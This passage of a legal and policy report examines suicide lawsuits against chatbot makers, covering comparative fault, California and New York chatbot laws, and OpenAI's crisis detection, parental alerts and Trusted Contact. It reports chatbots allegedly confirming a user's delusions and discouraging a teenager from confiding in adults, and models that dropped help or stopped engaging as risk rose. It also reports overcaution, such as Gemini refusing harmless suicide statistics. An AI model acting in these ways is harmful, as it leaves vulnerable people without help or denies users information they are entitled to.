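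The court ruled on 19 February 2026 that the suicides did not automatically defeat the families' claims, and that Amazon had a duty to use reasonable care in selling the product, Bloomberg Law (2026) reports. The families still have to prove their case. On 12 March, in a similar suit, the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, found that the plaintiffs had adequately pleaded both claims before it. The judges rejected Amazon's argument that the plaintiffs first needed to show the product was defective, because Washington's statute lets people sue a seller for negligence without proving a defect.

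Reed Smith's *Scott If That Isn't Superseding Cause Then We Don't Know What Is*, by lawyers who defend drug companies, calls the families' theory one of absolute liability. Their worry is reasonable, because many useful products can kill and any seller can foresee that some buyer will be suicidal. If such general foreseeability were enough, a shop could be liable for almost anything it sells. It may be better to limit a company's liability by what it knew about the particular danger and how easily it could have acted.

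The table compares four suits on that point.

| Suit | What the company supplied | What it could know about the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *McCollum v. CBS* (1988) | Recorded songs | Nothing | Dismissed |
| *Watters v. TSR* (1990) | A fantasy role-playing game | Nothing | Judgment for the maker |
| *Scott v. Amazon* (2026) | A dangerous product | Purchases and other account data | May proceed |
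| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) | A chatbot | Months of messages | Most claims proceeded, then settled |

In *Watters*, a federal appeals court reasoned that a game company could not check every player's mental condition, so the only sure way to protect fragile players would be to stop selling the game. A chatbot company has other options, because some users describe their mental condition in the conversation and the software can respond. In a brief in the *Scott* case, the privacy group EPIC argued similarly that Amazon's data gives it unusual insight into how customers may use their purchases. This argument is much stronger against OpenAI if its systems flagged Raine's messages at the time.

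These decisions apply different laws, and a California court may not follow Washington's. The families can still cite *Scott* as an example of a state's highest court rejecting, at an early stage, the argument that a suicidal person's deliberate misuse decides the case.

### Misuse in California product law

Californian product law defines misuse more narrowly than OpenAI does in its filing. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the company proves that the use was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the jury should therefore consider it the sole cause of the harm.

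A user can therefore break the terms of use without committing misuse in this sense, just as a speeding driver breaks the law in a way car makers can foresee. OpenAI would find this defence hard to prove, because its instructions to the model show that it anticipated suicidal users and attempts to get around the rules.

OpenAI could concede that it expected some users to be suicidal teenagers, but argue that it could not have foreseen one ignoring more than 100 referrals and disguising his purpose. The defence could therefore depend on how narrowly a court describes the use. But almost any event becomes extraordinary if lawyers add enough detail, and people in a suicidal crisis often refuse help.

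### Dividing the damages

Misuse that a company could foresee may still count against the user as comparative fault. The jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and if the user has died, the user's percentage reduces what the family receives. The California Supreme Court adopted this rule for negligence in 1975 and extended it to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978).

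Suppose that a jury values a family's losses at $10 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the deceased. The family receives:

$10,000,000 × (1 − 0.40) = $6,000,000

In California, a family can recover damages however large their relative's share of the fault. If the damages were $10 million and the relative was 90% at fault, the family would still receive $1 million. Many other states set a cut-off. In Florida, where Garcia sued, someone more than half at fault for their own harm generally recovers nothing in a negligence case. If the deceased was 60% at fault, the family would get $4 million in California and nothing in Florida. A company therefore gains far more in Florida from persuading a jury to put the deceased's share slightly above half instead of slightly below.

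The calculation changes again if the jury also blames someone else, such as a doctor. In California, a defendant may have to pay the whole recoverable amount for economic losses, such as funeral costs and lost support, but only its own share for losses such as companionship. Suppose $2 million of the $10 million is economic, and the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the deceased, 50% to the company and 10% to a doctor. The company could owe $1.2 million for the economic losses, which is the $2 million minus the deceased's 40%, and $4 million for the rest, for a total of $5.2 million. Parents can also lose part of their own award if the jury finds that they were careless, so a company has a financial reason to look for fault throughout the family.

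Jurors have no formula for choosing the 40%. They might consider how much the user steered the conversation, how often the chatbot had warned the user and whether it volunteered something harmful. Under AB 316, a California law described below, they cannot assign the model a share of responsibility.

**Age and mental state.** In California, a child is expected to be as careful as a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. A jury would therefore compare Raine with other 16-year-olds. It would normally expect less care from a 13-year-old such as Juliana Peralta, though it could still find either child partly at fault.

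Courts disagree about how far mental illness should reduce a person's share of the blame for harming themselves. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let a hospital blame a patient for harming herself, since preventing that was part of the hospital's duty. In *Hobart v. Shin* (1998), the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider the fault of a university student who had died by suicide while her doctor was treating her as an outpatient. A chatbot user, like the student, is not in a hospital, which favours the company. But the New Jersey court's reasoning applies well to self-harm safeguards, because a company that builds one to protect suicidal users shouldn't be able to reduce its liability merely by pointing out that a user was suicidal.

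OpenAI can't count on Raine's acceptance of its terms of use to bind his estate. In California, someone under 18 can cancel most contracts they make, either before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If they die in that period, their heirs or representative can cancel instead. Even for adults, California courts have long refused to let companies disclaim strict liability for personal injuries, which weakens the clause saying that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk".

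The terms may still be useful as evidence, whether or not a teenager made a valid contract, because a warning he read could affect the jury's view of his choices. Arnold & Porter notes that failure-to-warn claims often depend on how visible a warning was, when it appeared and how often. A crisis referral in the conversation is therefore better evidence for OpenAI than a rule on a page Raine may never have opened.

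### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The law still lets a company blame the user, because it expressly preserves other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. It would allow all of OpenAI's main arguments about Raine, including those based on his earlier suicidal thoughts and his alleged workarounds. A company could also argue that it had no way to foresee a particular reply, which is close to the forbidden defence that the model acted alone. Judges will have to decide when evidence about unpredictability amounts to that defence.

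It's also unclear whether AB 316 covers the older cases. California courts generally presume that a new law doesn't apply to earlier events, and Raine died more than eight months before AB 316 took effect. This may matter little in his case, since OpenAI has put the responsibility on him rather than the model.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the bill would classify certain AI systems as products and let people sue developers and deployers for negligent design, failure to warn and strict liability. The firm called its passage uncertain in February 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Classifying chatbots as products would help families get their cases to a jury, but it would not settle how much blame the jury should put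 on the user.

### The cases still under way

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge manages the disputes the suits share, such as which internal records OpenAI must hand over, but the suits remain separate. Murphy paused them all until a trial judge was assigned and did not rule on whether any claim was sound.

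OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine opposed it. The order doesn't give Raine's reasons, but his suit was the oldest, and he had the most to lose from a delay. With coordination, families can share the cost of experts and documents, and OpenAI can argue a common defence once. But a single ruling that ChatGPT is a service could damage every family's case.

The San Francisco Focal reports that by 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families who are still finding out whether they can hold OpenAI legally responsible. Public reports give no trial date.

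Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man with paranoid delusions, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate is suing OpenAI in a related federal case, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed and expanded his delusions. Her estate is suing OpenAI separately in the California proceeding. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because the two suits overlap, and he refused on 13 April 2026. The ruling was procedural and did not find OpenAI at fault.

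Seeborg's reasons bear on how courts may treat suicide. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he thought a chatbot could encourage violence toward others without encouraging self-harm in the same way, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk and not the other. The two estates also face different arguments about fault. OpenAI can try to reduce the award to Soelberg's estate by blaming him for what he wrote and did. There is no suggestion that Adams steered the chatbot, so her estate doesn't face that argument, although a jury could still assign her son a share of the fault, which would reduce what OpenAI pays for her non-economic losses.

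Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they weren't. A user's conduct matters much less to this claim, because a company can mislead parents about a safeguard before any child tries to get around it. Some of the complaints cite how easily users can get around the safeguards as evidence against OpenAI.

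## Detecting a crisis and changing the product

A lawsuit can only assign responsibility after someone has been harmed. To prevent harm, a company has to detect the danger while the person is still writing, make the chatbot respond well and, in many cases, involve another person. OpenAI and Character.AI have changed their products at each of these steps, mostly since families began to sue, and lawmakers now require some of the changes.

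### Noticing the danger

The simplest detector scores each message separately, so it works best when someone says plainly that they want to die. Clinicians consider much more than the latest message. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who have been suicidal, says that past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors. Most AI systems have no record of either.

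Even clinicians can't predict who will die by suicide. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who thought that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A detector can at most identify people whom someone should ask about suicide.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced an update that connects warning signs across separate chats. A model writes a short factual note about a serious risk, and the software stores the note for a limited time and gives it to ChatGPT when a later request makes it relevant. In OpenAI's tests of suicide and self-harm cases, the update increased safe replies by 50% in long conversations and by 39% when the signs were in different chats. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50% increase could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

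The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 on average for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A wrong note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as suicidal until the note expired. But an accurate note about Adam Raine's earlier disclosures could have made ChatGPT less likely to accept his claim that he was writing fiction.

The update may have done little for people in the early stages of a crisis. Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards and found that it still handled scattered warning signs poorly, though many of their scenarios were milder than the acute danger OpenAI had worked on.

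### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, which is the share OpenAI estimated show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Among a million users, that is 1,500 people. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 1,350 and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, it adds 9,985 false alarms. The share of flagged users who are really at risk is

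1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

Despite the detector's apparent accuracy, 88 of every 100 people it flags are not at risk, because people who are not at risk far outnumber those who are. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 740 users who are not at risk.

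Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms. If they confirmed 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 5% of the others, 71% of the remaining flags would be right, but the detector and reviewers together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk. Across 800 million weekly users, this detector would produce about nine million flags a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take roughly 19,000 full-time workers. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so it must be using a much stricter threshold or sending them only a small fraction of the flags, such as those on accounts where there is someone to alert.

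The same detector is far more useful for users who have already disclosed suicidal thoughts. If it checked 10,000 of them and 10% were currently at risk, it would flag 900 people correctly and 90 wrongly, so 91% of its flags would be right. In practice the figure would be lower, because people who have been suicidal often mention it when they are safe.

How sure a company needs to be depends on what it will do next. A 12% chance of danger is enough reason to ask whether someone is safe, because users who are not in danger lose only a few seconds. Alerting parents at that level would produce more than seven false alarms for every real one, and some of those parents would be violent, or would learn something their child had good reason to keep private.

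Sending the police is riskier still. People consulted for the primer told Saltz and Leibowicz that forced rescue can go badly, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. As of early 2026, the two knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

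Review also intrudes on users' privacy, even if no alert follows. In the example, reviewers would read the messages of nearly 10,000 people who were not at risk to find 1,350 who were. Many of those messages would contain the kind of thing people tell a doctor, but chatbot conversations generally lack the legal protections that cover medical records.

### Changing the reply

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced in September that the company would route some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports OpenAI as saying that these models apply safety guidelines more consistently. Routing is a sensible use of an unreliable detector because a false alarm only gives the user a slower and perhaps more cautious reply, but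 routing can't help someone whose distress the detector misses.

The company then updated ChatGPT's default model. In October 2025, it estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often than before. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult cases found 52% fewer undesired replies. On an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, the share of replies that met the standards rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by about 61%.

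These results are similar enough that the improvement is probably real. However, OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the test cases, and a reply that doesn't "fully comply" could be anything from slightly clumsy to deadly. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies. Two clinicians who each marked a random half of the replies undesirable would have agreed 50% of the time, so this is only about halfway from chance to complete agreement. Better scores on this standard also don't guarantee that a model will keep recommending help for longer, since Nepal and colleagues found that newer models stopped sooner.

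OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after complaints, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Retiring the model protected people from its weaknesses but also took a familiar companion away from users who had said they relied on it.

### Separate rules for minors

OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026 so that ChatGPT could apply teenage settings to accounts that seemed to belong to minors. ChatGPT also applies those settings when a user's age is uncertain, and adults can remove them by proving their age. OpenAI added a product called ChatGPT for Teens in August, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). When those states sued in October, OpenAI cited its parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages.

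Character.AI went further. In March 2025, it began sending weekly activity summaries to parents whose children had signed them up. That October, it announced a ban on open-ended chat for users under 18, which took full effect in late November after a period of daily time limits. A teenager who passes for an adult can still use open-ended chat, and Liao and colleagues found in 2026 that Character.AI's characters often gave harmful replies to simulated suicidal users.

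The ban may not last, because the company is now in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general have asked for protections for children in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They point out that the restrictions on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

Experts disagree about whether teenagers should use chatbots for emotional support. A November 2025 review by Common Sense Media, a child safety group, and Stanford psychiatrists rated the risk "unacceptable". The reviewers found that chatbots missed warning signs that appeared gradually, and worried that teenagers would trust a chatbot's mental health advice because it was good at homework. However, someone consulted for the Partnership on AI workshop asked whether chatbots could act as gatekeepers. Keeping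 teenagers away from chatbots prevents harmful replies but also removes a chance to lead them to someone who could help.

### Bringing in a person

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the launch of alerts for parents on 29 September 2025. A parent and a teenager must first link their accounts. If software then detects possible self-harm and a reviewer sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company admits it will sometimes raise a false alarm but says this is better than staying silent. If a teenager unlinks the accounts, OpenAI notifies the parent.

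This system would have helped Raine only if his family had set it up first. His parents thought of ChatGPT as a homework tool, so they might have seen no reason to.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults. A user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. After a human review, the contact gets a brief message that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. Users choose the contact in advance, probably while calm, so the feature avoids much of the objection that it is paternalistic. But people with nobody to name can't use it, and users can remove their contact even during a crisis.

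OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour, which is fast for a company of its size but slow for some crises. Many of the patients Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed had acted within minutes, so an alert is more likely to help someone who is in danger for days than someone who acts on impulse.

Clinicians use the term "warm handoff" for introducing a patient directly to the next helper. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study of young patients with depression or anxiety in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral. A chatbot that shows a phone number leaves the hardest part, making the call, to a user who may already have refused. Participants at the workshop thought chatbot companies had largely failed to solve the problem of handoffs.

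### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an operator must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal statements, and must refer the user to a crisis service when it detects such a statement. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*. The law also requires regular notices that the user isn't talking to a human.

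California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, similarly requires a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Both laws require a referral but don't specify what should happen if the user refuses it. They don't require the chatbot to ask whether the person is safe, find out what is stopping them from getting help, or suggest someone else to contact. New York's word "address" and California's "preventing" might cover later replies, but a court would have to decide how far. The chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' audit almost always gave a referral, including those that dropped the subject after one refusal.

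From July 2027, operators in California must also report how many referrals they issued each year. That number will be hard to interpret because it rises both with the number of distressed users and with how often the chatbot repeats a referral, and it doesn't show whether anyone called. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft that would have required outside audits and counts of how often the chatbot, rather than the user, had raised suicide. Those counts would have been direct evidence on the user-provocation defence, but the final law omits them. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

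California passed a stronger law for children, SB 1119, in September 2026 and named it Adam's Law after Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is weaker. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct way to reach a helpline. A company could therefore comply by showing a helpline button, even if the child ignores it. The operator must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

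Other parts of Adam's Law do apply after a refusal. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming a special understanding of a child, discouraging the child from confiding in an appropriate adult, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The first two closely match replies that Raine's family says he received. By default, the law also limits children to an hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off memory across conversations except for information needed to keep the child safe.

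Most of these rules start on 1 July 2027. The law also deletes SB 243's protections for minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, but it doesn't delay that change. California laws normally take effect in the January after they are signed, so minors appear to lose the old protections six months before they gain the new ones.

OpenAI supported the law, while a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called its requirements too prescriptive. A group representing startups objected to the cost, although the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. New York followed in late October 2026 with wider limits on how chatbots may behave with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

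### What caution costs

People who avoid helplines for fear of a forced hospital stay may also avoid a chatbot if they know it could report them. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 suicidal users confide in a chatbot and 10% of them get help. If alerts raised this to 15%, 50 more people would get help. But if a third of the users stopped confiding, 15% of the remaining 667 would be about 100 people, the same number as without alerts. A company that counted only successful alerts would not notice the users who had stopped confiding.

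Time limits could also cut someone off at a dangerous moment. Adam's Law sets a two-hour limit with no explicit exception for a child in crisis, and OpenAI's parental controls include quiet hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT. A parent may reasonably want a child to sleep, but the software could still show a helpline or allow a short safety conversation during those hours.

Caution can also block harmless questions. The primer notes that in McBain's study, Gemini wouldn't say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. A student can find that number elsewhere, but a bereaved parent or a novelist who wants to discuss grief may conclude from the refusal that the subject is shameful. Some adult users have complained that OpenAI's safety measures could lead it to treat them like children, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

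### Blocking a request and blocking a person

The table sorts the main product changes by what they take away from a user and what help they add.

| Change | Date | What it blocks | What help it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to reasoning models | September 2025 | Nothing | A more careful reply |
| OpenAI's parental controls | September 2025 | Some content, and use at hours a parent chooses | An alert to a parent |
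| Character.AI's ban for minors | November 2025 | Open-ended chat | Nothing directly |
| Age prediction | January 2026 | Some content for suspected minors | Teenage settings without a parent's involvement |
| Retirement of GPT-4o | February 2026 | One model | Replies from newer models |
| Trusted Contact | May 2026 | Nothing | An alert to a chosen adult |
| Notes across chats | May 2026 | Dangerous details | Replies that take earlier warning signs into account |

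A company can withhold dangerous details without treating the user as an adversary, as Shneidman's session with his patient showed. Saltz and Leibowicz list restricting access to lethal means among the measures that evidence supports. Withholding information is similar enough to restricting physical objects that companies have a good reason to do it, although a determined person may find the information elsewhere.

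The case for blocking the person is much weaker, because closing an account or ending a chat may leave a suicidal user alone. The primer describes a study by Judd and colleagues (2025) in which an open model became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk, which the researchers called contrary to clinical best practice. An age limit is easier to defend because it applies before a crisis and to everyone under 18, but it can also remove a source of support.

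The evidence for the more helpful changes is also mostly indirect. OpenAI has measured whether replies meet its standards, not whether users are safer afterwards. Trusted Contact could make better evidence possible if OpenAI asked people, when they enrol, to agree to a follow-up survey and to let researchers contact the person they chose. Researchers could then compare different replies to users who refuse a referral, and learn what happened even to users who had stopped writing to the chatbot.
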